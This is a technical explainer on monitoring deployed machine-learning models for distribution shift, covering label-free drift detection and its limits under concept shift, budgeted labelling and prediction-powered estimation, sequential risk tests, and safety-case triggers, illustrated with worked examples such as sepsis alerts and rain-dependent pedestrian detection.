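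Because the contributions add up to the prediction, any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of contributions. But the contributions can change while the predictions stay the same. Suppose a risk score is the sum of one term for age and one for blood pressure. If patients are older but have lower blood pressure, the two changes can cancel out in the score.

Attribution monitoring identifies shifts that affect a model's behaviour, but it cannot separate the harmful ones from the rest. To infer harm from a change in attributions, a team has to assume that the model becomes less accurate when it uses its features differently, which is often false. For example, if a hospital admits more elderly patients, age will contribute more to the predicted risk, and the higher predictions may be correct.

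### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Leest and colleagues estimate the harm by recreating the observed shift in labelled reference data, where they can measure its effect on accuracy. In their music streaming example, a failed table join set many users' activity counts to zero. A team could set the same share of counts to zero in the reference data and see how many more predictions are wrong. That increase in errors is also an estimate of how much repairing the join would improve accuracy.

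This only works if the team identifies the cause correctly. More zeros could also mean that more users have stopped listening. In that case, the team should give more weight to inactive users in the reference data and leave their records unchanged, which may produce a very different estimate. In experiments with simulated faults, treating population changes and data faults separately generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gain from repairs.

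## What happens when the relation between inputs and labels changes

Suppose pathologists stop counting a certain low-grade lesion as cancer, while the same kinds of images keep arriving. The screening model still flags those lesions, so its error rate rises. No label-free monitor can detect this, because the distributions of the images and the model's outputs haven't changed.

### When only the labelling changes

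A monitor computes its reading from the deployment inputs, the reference data and the fixed model. It may also use random numbers, for example to shuffle the data or train a second model. It does not use the new labels. If the inputs have the same joint distribution as before, the reading therefore also has the same distribution as before, and

Pr(alarm | only the labelling changed) = Pr(alarm | nothing changed).

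The right-hand side is the false alarm rate. If it is 5%, the monitor raises an alarm for 5% of batches after the change, whether the model is now wrong on 7% of cases or 70%. Larger batches do not improve detection. The argument applies to monitors based on two-sample tests, confidence scores, feature attributions, and disagreement between models trained on the old labels. An accuracy estimator that gave about 94% before the change will still give about 94% after it.

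Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, extends the argument to monitors that accumulate evidence over time and to changes that slightly affect the inputs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the monitor receives with and without the change. Sanderink's bound then implies

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + δ.

With a false alarm rate of 5% and δ = 0.1, a monitor can detect the change at most 15% of the time. Even if each feature keeps its distribution, δ can be above zero because the relations between features could still change.

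Sanderink also tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a model that predicts the classifier's error on each image. The average predicted error over 10,000 images detected corrupted photographs with an AUC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The theorem guarantees the 0.5, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

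### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Accuracy is *identifiable* if the available distributions determine its value. Garg and colleagues assume that a team knows the reference distribution P(X, Y) and the deployment input distribution Q(X) exactly, as if it had unlimited reference data and unlabelled deployment data. Their Proposition 1 states that, with no restrictions on the classifier, its deployment accuracy is identifiable if and only if P(X, Y), Q(X) and the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine Q(Y | X).

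If the team can work out Q(Y | X), it knows how likely each prediction is to be right, and it can average these probabilities over Q(X) to get the accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose two different labelling rules, Q(Y | X) and Q′(Y | X), both fit what the team knows. If there are only two labels, the team can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever Q makes label 1 more likely than Q′ does, and 1 wherever Q makes it less likely. On every input where the rules differ, this classifier is wrong more often under Q than under Q′. Its accuracy therefore has two possible values, and the team cannot tell from its data which is correct.

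The proposition is about classifiers in general because a particular classifier can be an exception. If the labels become more predictable on some inputs and less predictable on others, the effects on the classifier's accuracy may cancel out, but a team would need the labels to know this had happened.

No method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). If the unlabelled data are the same under two labelling rules but the model's accuracy differs, any method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong for at least one.

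### One set of unlabelled data, many possible error rates

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Half of the reference cases are positive. A single feature equals 1 in 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, so it equals 1 in 60% of all cases. The model predicts "positive" when the feature is 1 and "negative" otherwise. It misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives, so its error rate is 20%.

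In deployment, the feature equals 1 in only 42% of cases. Without labels, this percentage is all the team can learn from the data, however many cases it collects.

Under label shift, the feature still equals 1 in 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. If π is the new share of positives, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.42, so π = 20%. The error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

Under covariate shift, the chance of an error at each value of the feature stays the same. In the reference data, 25% of cases with a 1 are negative and 12.5% of cases with a 0 are positive. The error rate is therefore 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5% = 17.75%.

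Under concept shift, any error rate is possible. The table gives the number of cases of each type among 10,000 deployment cases.

| Kind of shift | Feature 1, positive | Feature 1, negative | Feature 0, positive | Feature 0, negative | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 1,800 | 2,400 | 200 | 5,600 | 26% |
| Covariate shift | 3,150 | 1,050 | 725 | 5,075 | 17.75% |
| Concept shift, best case | 4,200 | 0 | 0 | 5,800 | 0% |
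| Concept shift, worst case | 0 | 4,200 | 5,800 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, 4,200 cases have a feature value of 1. The model has become worse if the cause is label shift and better if it is covariate shift.

This choice is built into the estimator, even if its users don't make it themselves. A calibrated model would have 75% confidence when the feature is 1 and 87.5% when it is 0. Its average confidence in deployment would be 82.25%, the same answer as under covariate shift. Another method estimates the new label frequencies from the model's predictions and reweights the reference cases to match. That method assumes label shift and would give 26%.

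The two assumptions sometimes give the same error rate. If the feature equalled 1 in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, the error rate would be 20% under either one. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and state that the error rates differ for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. Their corollary still holds, since it requires only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

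### Assumptions that restore an answer

Covariate shift makes accuracy identifiable if every kind of deployment input also occurs in the reference data. Label shift does so if the inputs differ enough between classes to reveal the new label frequencies. *Sparse joint shift*, the assumption behind the SEES method, allows the labels and a few features to change together. If X_I denotes those few features and X_rest the others, the assumption is

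Q(X_rest | X_I, Y) = P(X_rest | X_I, Y).

Suppose a new virus variant makes infection more common, especially among older people. The chance of infection at a given age has changed, so this is not covariate shift. The age distribution of infected people has also changed, so it is not label shift. But if the variant causes the same symptoms as before, we can use symptoms to estimate the new infection rate in each age group. For example, suppose 60% of infected people and 20% of others have a cough. If 40% of younger people and 52% of older people now have a cough, their infection rates are 50% and 80%.

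The team does not have to know in advance that age changed. For categorical data, SEES searches for the small set of features that best explains the unlabelled data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proves that the answer is unique if, whichever few features changed, the remaining features have sufficiently different distributions across the labels. This condition cannot hold if more than half of the features are allowed to change.

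The paper simulated such a variant with real COVID-19 test data. The infection rate rose from 40% in both age groups to 50% among younger people and 80% among older ones, and the model's error rate rose by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a rise of 16.7 points, a label shift method 26.3, and a covariate shift method only 1.6. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumption of SEES. On real differences between US states in an employment task, the typical estimation error was about 3 points for SEES and 5.2 for the other two methods.

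Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption but cannot confirm one. In the example with one feature, label shift requires the feature to equal 1 in between 30% and 90% of cases. If the figure were 20%, the team could reject label shift. With many features, label shift and sparse joint shift restrict the inputs in more ways, which gives the team more chances to detect a violation. Covariate shift allows each familiar kind of input to occur at any frequency, so unlabelled data cannot contradict it, and it remains a possible explanation even when another assumption fits perfectly. The team has to choose between assumptions using what it knows about the cause of the change, such as a new scanner, a new group of patients or a new diagnostic rule.

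### How common concept shift is

Concept shift is common in tabular data, at least between places. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, 2023) built a testbed called WhyShift from labelled tabular datasets. They examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model trained on one was much less accurate on the other. Concept shift was the main cause of the drop in accuracy in 80% of the pairs.

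Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using 7,650 pairs of places from three tabular datasets. They contrast tables with images, where covariate shift is more common because an image usually contains everything needed to label it. Tables often leave out variables that affect the label.

A missing variable can cause concept shift even if nothing about individual people has changed. Suppose 20% of borrowers with large debts default, compared with 2% of other borrowers, but the lender does not record debts. In a region where 10% of applicants with a given income have large debts, 3.8% of all applicants with that income default. In a region where 40% have large debts, 9.2% default. The model receives the same income in both regions, but the chance of default is more than twice as high in the second.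 Recording the debts would turn the concept shift into covariate shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues selected pairs with large accuracy losses, and nearly all of them compared different places, so the 80% figure does not give the chance that a deployed model will encounter concept shift. In the one pair that compared different times, the loss came mostly from covariate shift. The figure is more relevant to a team that takes a model to a new region than to one that monitors the same population from month to month.

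The kind of shift in a deployed system is often hard to identify. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. COVID-19 may have changed how likely a given set of vital signs was to indicate sepsis, which would be concept shift. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives dataset shift only as a possible cause. Many patients were severely ill, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a hospital that is short of staff.

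### Data faults that look like concept shift

In the music streaming example, extra zeros in the activity counts can come from a failed table join or from users who have become less active. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the F1 score of the model that predicts which subscribers will leave. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate.

| Cause of the extra zeros | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
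|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes zero activity has the same relation to the outcome as it did in the reference data. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes the records have changed but the outcomes have not. Each method works well when its assumption is true, but when the assumption is false, it does worse than an estimate that assumes no change. Neither method helps when both causes are present.

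The inputs alone cannot distinguish the two causes, but records from the data pipeline can, such as a flag showing which joins failed. Leest and colleagues' method, *counterfactual model testing*, recreates a shift on labelled data. It uses such records to reproduce the fault, and estimates the population change from features that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. For faults that removed values from the subscriber data, its average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change.

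Leest and colleagues assumed in these experiments that the team had correctly identified every fault. Even then, the method cannot detect a change in the behaviour of otherwise similar users. In a simulated deployment over 12 weeks, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall was already in the original data before the researchers added any faults, and they did not establish its cause. The labels that revealed it would have arrived 37 days later.

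### Visible signs of concept shift

The impossibility proof requires the input distribution to stay exactly the same, which may be rare in practice. A new disease, for example, changes both the symptoms patients arrive with and the diagnoses those symptoms indicate. A drift detector can then raise an alarm about the change in symptoms, but the alarm does not measure how much the relation between symptoms and diagnoses has changed.

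Some detectors of concept shift rely on the inputs changing at the same time. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes MD3, which counts how many inputs fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. MD3 detected drift reliably in ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, with far fewer false alarms than tests on the features. By the proof above, it could have detected concept shift only where the inputs also changed.

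The size of the change in inputs may also indicate how much their relation to the labels has changed. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 social science studies in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the differences between sites. However, on a standardized scale, the remaining change in the relation between characteristics and outcomes was often smaller than the change in the characteristics. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

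Jin and colleagues expect the pattern when many small, random differences separate two populations, as when laboratories try to replicate the same study, but not when something systematic changes, such as recruiting middle-aged people instead of students. A new diagnostic rule is also a systematic change, and it can change the labels without affecting the inputs. The study concerned the results of experiments, so its bound may not apply to the accuracy of a classifier.

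Other evidence can reveal a change that the inputs do not. One kind is a proxy, an observation related to whether predictions are right, such as the nurses' complaints in Michigan. Part of an outcome may also be available early. Sanderink studied a model that ranks about 100 stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. The model's uncertainty scores for individual stocks, when combined, barely identified the days on which the ranking failed (AUC about 0.55). A monitor that compared the ranking with returns over part of the period reached an AUC of 0.796 on its own detection task. When the relation between inputs and returns broke down, the monitor typically raised an alarm 25 trading days earlier than a moving average of complete outcomes. This was a simulation on historical data for one group of stocks, so the size of the advantage may not generalize.

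### Monitors that use labels to identify the kind of change

If labels arrive quickly, a monitor can check directly whether the same inputs still lead to the same labels. WATCH, developed by Prinster and colleagues, runs two test martingales side by side. The input martingale tests whether new inputs lie unusually far from earlier ones. The label martingale tests whether the model's errors are unusually large. When the input martingale detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting the earlier cases to match the new inputs, so that the label martingale does not raise an alarm for a covariate shift the model can handle. The combination of results suggests a diagnosis:

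| Input martingale | Label martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

If the inputs and the labelling change together, both martingales can raise an alarm, and WATCH would attribute a concept shift to extreme inputs.

On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected harmful shifts after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases. An earlier method, which tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value, needed 537 to 803. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. When both controlled only the average number of cases before a false alarm, the difference was small on two of the three datasets. Early versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since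 added it and report that the experiments are unaffected.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures changes in the inputs and in the labelling on the same scale. Let Z record whether a case comes from the reference data or from recent data. The *mutual information* I(Z; X) measures how much the inputs reveal about Z, and it splits neatly from the part that the labels add:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

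The last term is zero exactly when P(Y | X) has not changed, no matter how much the inputs have changed. The monitor estimates both terms by training one domain classifier on the inputs and another on the inputs and labels together. The improvement from adding the labels estimates I(Z; Y | X).

In the example with one feature, I(Z; X) is 0.016 whatever the cause of the change. I(Z; Y | X) is 0 under covariate shift but 0.034 under label shift, because label shift also changes the probability of a label given the feature. Telling the two shifts apart therefore requires labels.

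If the old and new inputs barely overlap, nobody can check whether the same input still has the same label, so Oda's monitor reports that the two periods are incomparable. If they overlap enough, it reports "real" drift when P(Y | X) has changed and "virtual" drift when only the distribution of inputs has changed.

In 40 runs on artificial data streams, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and correctly identified the kind of change every time. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The monitor needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. Oda's own implementation of WATCH detected abrupt rule changes within 34 to 51 cases but missed three of five subtler changes. On a stream of insect data with five known changes, the inputs and the labelling changed together every time, which supports the view that concept shift is often partly visible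 in the inputs.

Identifying the type of shift before retraining can avoid unnecessary labelling. Retraining after a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas retraining after a change in the labelling rule raised accuracy from 60% to 86%.

Concept shift takes longer to detect when labels arrive late. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected concept shift after 2,300 cases instead of 1,300, and with a delay of 2,000 cases it took 3,300. The monitor detected covariate shift as quickly as before because it needs no labels to do so. If labels take three years, as for some cancers missed at screening, such a monitor would report a concept shift at least three years late unless the team paid experts to label some recent cases sooner.

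## Checking an alarm with a small labelled sample

After a drift alarm, the usual next step is to pay experts to label some recent cases, because similar changes in the inputs can accompany very different changes in the error rate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US census data. The inputs to an income model differed from those in California by similar amounts in Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

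The model's error rate on a random labelled sample from the batch is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on the whole batch, even if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Unlike label-free estimation, this method requires no assumption about the shift.

### Which cases to label

Suppose an alarm concerns a batch of 10,000 cases. A domain classifier identifies 2,000 of them as unlike the reference data and 8,000 as familiar. The model is wrong on 20% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the familiar ones, or 8% overall, but the team doesn't know these error rates. It can label 100 cases.

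If the team picks the 100 cases at random, it will find about eight errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 8% with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If it labels only unfamiliar cases, it will find about 20 errors. These help show where the model fails, but 20% is far too high an estimate of the batch's error rate. No weighting can correct it, because the familiar cases had no chance of being selected.

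In a *stratified* sample, the team divides the batch into groups and samples at random within each. Suppose it labels 60 unfamiliar cases and finds 12 errors, then labels 40 familiar ones and finds two. The raw error rate of 14% is again too high. To correct it, the team divides each error by the probability that it would have selected that case:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ error_i / π_i,

where N is the size of the batch, π_i is the selection probability, and the sum runs over the labelled cases. Each unfamiliar case represents 33.3 cases in the batch and each familiar case represents 200. The 14 errors therefore represent 400 + 400 = 800 errors in 10,000 cases, which gives the correct 8%.

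The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, slightly larger than a simple random sample would give, but the standard error for the error rate on unfamiliar cases falls from 9 points to 5. Labelling 20 unfamiliar and 80 familiar cases, in proportion to their numbers, would reduce the standard error of the overall rate to 2.6 points. The better split depends on whether the team wants to measure the harm or find its source.

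Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases on which the model is least certain, since it often performs worst there. Without weights, this too overstates the error rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose cases one at a time, with a higher probability for cases that seem likely to be wrong. If the team labels M of N cases and picks the m-th with probability q_m, that case gets the weight

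v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

Under random selection every weight is 1. In a large batch, a case with four times the usual chance of selection counts for about a quarter as much.

Kossen and colleagues used this method with an ensemble of additional networks that predicted where the model would be wrong. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image collections, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. When they instead relied on the model's own uncertainty in a test with little training data, the estimates for one standard network were worse than with random sampling. This is probably because the method rarely selects the model's confident mistakes, and gives them very large weights when it does.

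*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines both ideas by favouring uncertain cases within each group. With 50 labels from a small breast cancer dataset, random sampling would have needed 65% more labels to match the combined method, and favouring uncertain cases without groups was slightly worse than random sampling. But with 80 labels from a digits dataset, the version without groups did better than the combined method. These experiments used fixed test sets, and a model's uncertainty may be a poorer guide to its errors after a shift.

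### How many random labels an audit needs

If a model's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, an audit that finds no errors must include enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%, which is roughly 3/p cases. The table also gives the number needed if the audit finds one error.

| Error rate below | Labels, no errors found | Labels, one error found |
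|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The smallest audit, which requires a model to get 59 cases in a row right, often fails good models. A model with a 2% error rate has only a 30% chance of passing. An audit of 181 cases that allows up to four errors also supports an error rate below 5%, and the same model would pass it 70% of the time.

The team has to decide in advance how many cases to label and how many errors to allow. Suppose it labels 59 cases and passes the model if it finds no errors, but if it finds one, it extends the sample to 93 and passes the model if it finds no more. A model with an error rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

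Auditing sensitivity takes many more labels when the disease is rare. To support the claim that a screening model misses fewer than 5% of cancers, a team needs at least 59 cancers, all of which the model flagged. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the team has to label about 7,400 randomly chosen women to find that many. The labels also have to be correct. A panel of radiologists can reread last week's mammograms, but it cannot label the cancers that only later follow-up would reveal.

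### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can make the same labels go further. It requires a predictor of the model's errors. This could be a second, larger model, with a predicted error wherever the two models disagree. The team averages the predicted errors over many unlabelled cases, then adds the average gap between true and predicted errors on a few labelled ones:

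estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ predicted error_j + (1/n) Σ (true error_i − predicted error_i).

The first sum covers the N unlabelled cases and the second covers the n labelled ones. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. The estimator is unbiased even if the predictor is bad, because the second term corrects the predictor's average error.

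Suppose the predictor flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled cases as errors. The team labels another 200 random cases and finds that the model is wrong on 30 of them (15%), while the predictor flags 22 (11%). The gap is 4 points, so the estimated error rate is 16%. How precise this is depends on whether the predictor flags the right cases:

| | Flagged, model wrong | Flagged, model right | Not flagged, model wrong | Not flagged, model right | Standard error |
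|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good predictor | 18 | 4 | 12 | 166 | 2.0 points |
| Useless predictor | 3 | 19 | 27 | 151 | 3.4 points |

The 200 labels alone give a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding the good predictor makes the estimate as precise as one from about 317 labels alone. The useless predictor reduces the precision to that of about 111 labels, so the team would do better to ignore it.

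A refined version multiplies the predictions by a factor λ, which is small when they correlate weakly with the true errors. In theory, this version never does worse than using the labels alone, but the team has to estimate λ from those same few labels. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the refinement to help, which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Using the same labels to estimate both λ and the error rate also makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half largely avoids this problem.

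Even a good predictor saves a limited number of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a predictor can multiply the effective number of random labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is its correlation with the true errors. For the good predictor above, ρ is 0.66 and the limit is 1.8. If the predictor is a second model that is no more accurate than the one under evaluation, the factor cannot exceed 2. This limit applies to teams that have already deployed their best model. A team that deployed a small model to save money can gain more by using a larger one as the predictor.

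How often a predictor agrees with the true errors does not reliably indicate how many labels it will save. In the example, a predictor that never flagged anything would agree in 85% of cases but save no labels.

The labelled cases also have to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. A team cannot calculate the gap from its old reference labels, because the predictor may make different mistakes after the shift. It can, however, make some new cases more likely to be labelled than others. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) examines a version of the method that divides each labelled case's gap by its probability of being labelled.

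### Testing whether the error rate has risen

Instead of auditing once after an alarm, a team can label some cases continuously and test the results as they arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that raises an alarm only when

lower bound on deployment error > upper bound on reference error + tolerance.

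The team calculates the upper bound once, from the reference data. It updates the lower bound with each new label, using methods related to test martingales so that the bound stays valid however often the team checks it. If the two bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ_S and δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. Late labels delay the alarm but do not invalidate it.

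For example, suppose the reference error rate is 8% and the tolerance is 5 points. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound on the reference error rate was about 2.5 points above the estimate. With that margin, the lower bound on the deployment error rate would have to exceed 15.5% to raise an alarm. If the true deployment error rate were 14%, it would exceed the team's 13% limit, but the test would usually not raise an alarm. More reference labels would narrow the gap between the estimate and its upper bound.

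In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered the images in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 points. Only shifting the digits' position consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they tested a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels and counted an error when the set left out the correct one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

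When the error rate varies over time, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the error rate is 8% for 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 517 cases to reach 15.5%. A team can start a new test at every step and respond to the first alarm from any of them, but this guarantees only an average time between false alarms.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

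Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add predicted errors to this test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. They compared it with the labels-only test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, a label-free monitor, and an ideal version that had every label. They capped the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 25%, which is high for practical use.

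The first task was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, and a larger network predicted the labels. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, but the label-free monitor never raised one. When squared error was the measure and the deployed model's own predictions replaced the larger network's, the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 790.

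In the second task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only labels. The third task was to decode radio signals while the direction they came from changed. The new monitor again detected the problem earlier on average.

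At one label per step, the monitor saved a modest number of labels, about 40 in the first task and 30 in the second, and it still raised the alarm more than 150 steps after the limit had been crossed. Better predictors led to earlier alarms. In the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 when a model with 3 billion parameters supplied the predicted answers, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

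Using predictions also widens the range of values that the confidence bound in this test has to allow for. A true error is either 0 or 1, but after adding and subtracting predictions at full weight, an estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. When the predictor was poor, a monitor with a fixed weight could therefore be slower than the labels-only test. A version that adjusted the weight using past labels performed about as well as labels alone.

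### Labelling when there is no alarm

If a team collects labels only after drift alarms, it will miss any change in the relationship between inputs and labels that leaves the inputs themselves unchanged. It therefore also needs to label a random sample of routine cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% with a single test at the 5% significance level, it needs about 150 labels. At five labels a day, collecting them takes about a month.

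Cao studies how to divide a limited labelling budget between routine labels and labels collected after the inputs change. If a team labels every hundredth case, a change just after one label goes unobserved for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that, when false alarms are strictly limited, adjusting the schedule in response to past labels cannot remove this kind of delay. Monitoring the inputs can remove it only if the inputs change too, because the team can then start labelling every case as soon as they shift.

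Cao's hybrid monitor therefore runs two schedules. One starts intensive labelling when recent inputs look shifted, and the other collects labels regardless of the inputs. Only measured errors can raise an alarm. In experiments on simulated and census data, detection by labels alone slowed as the labelling budget shrank, while the delay of the input-triggered schedule hardly changed.

This monitor uses many labels on harmless shifts. Cao set the labelling budget on unshifted data, so after a lasting harmless shift the input trigger led to requests for almost every label. A team with a fixed budget has to reserve part of it for the routine sample. Otherwise a harmless change, such as a new scanner, could use up the labels needed to detect a new diagnostic rule.

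## Using monitors to reopen a reliability claim

A reliability claim usually forms part of a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument depends on assumptions about that environment, such as which scanners a hospital uses or how often it rains. If a monitor shows that one of these assumptions no longer holds, the claim needs new evidence.

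### Estimation errors and integrity targets

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the function fails dangerously when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand |
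|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The ranges run from 10⁻⁵ at the lenient end of level 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strict end of level 4.

Label-free estimators are far too imprecise for most of these targets. On census data, the best estimator in the comparison by Białek and colleagues was off by about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy, and errors on unfamiliar images often exceeded ten points. If a claim bounds the failure probability at 0.1% and the actual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model fails twice as often and the claim is false. But accuracy has fallen only from 99.9% to 99.8%, and an estimator with a typical error of one point cannot detect a drop that small.

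Estimation errors would probably be smaller for a model that is almost always right. But distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would require the model's calibration to be correct to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Even measuring an error rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 labelled reference cases, and the calibration would then have to still hold after the drift.

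An error rate also counts every mistake equally. Missing a pedestrian 200 metres away raises it as much as missing one directly in front of the car. The integrity levels concern only dangerous failures, and they apply to a whole safety function, of which the model may be one part. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and its detector misses one in 1,000, the detector misses one every 100 hours on average. If every miss were dangerous, other safeguards would have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 misses for the safety function to reach even level 1.

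### Doubling the share of heavy rain

Suppose 90% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in clear weather, where the detector fails with probability 0.0005. The other 10% happen in heavy rain, where it fails with probability 0.005. The overall failure probability is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095,

which is within a bound of 0.001. If heavy rain rises to 20% of encounters, the total becomes

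0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0014,

and the claim no longer holds. The team can detect this with a rain sensor. It needs no new labels and no estimate of the model's current accuracy.

The two failure probabilities come from earlier tests with labels, and only the shares of clear weather and heavy rain come from monitoring. If the share of heavy rain is r, the total failure probability is 0.0005 + 0.0045r, so the claim holds if r is at most 11.1%.

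The figure of 0.0014 depends on the assumption that the detector still fails as often in each kind of weather as it did in the tests. Importance weighting requires the same kind of assumption. But the team can reopen the claim without believing the figure, because the evidence supported the claim only for a rain share of up to 11.1%, and the share is now higher. A monitor can therefore give enough reason to challenge a claim even when it is not good enough to support one.

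The rain sensor would miss other changes that are just as harmful. If the failure probability in heavy rain rose from 0.005 to 0.01, perhaps because pedestrians started wearing darker raincoats, the total failure probability would be 0.00145. The share of heavy rain would still be 10%, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

### Designing a trigger

A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that links a monitor reading to an action. For the rain example, the team could set one up in six steps:

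1. Write the assumption into the safety case. Here it is that heavy rain accounts for at most 11.1% of encounters.
2. Choose a statistic that tracks the assumption. The share of encounters in heavy rain is better than the share of driving hours, because the failure probability is per encounter and there may be fewer pedestrians about when it rains.
3. Set a threshold and calculate the false alarm rate.
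4. Choose an interim restriction that takes effect as soon as the statistic crosses the threshold, such as handing control to a human driver in heavy rain.
5. Specify the labelled evidence that would restore the claim.
6. Name the person who may lift the restriction, preferably somebody outside the team that runs the model.

The third step involves a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose there are 1,000 independent encounters a month and the true share of rain is still 10%. With a threshold of 11.1%, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 11% of months, and at least one in about three years out of four. Raising the threshold to 12.5% reduces this to about one year in 20. The monitor would still almost certainly detect a rise to 20% within a month. But a rise to 12% also breaks the claim, and the monitor would detect it in only about 30% of months.

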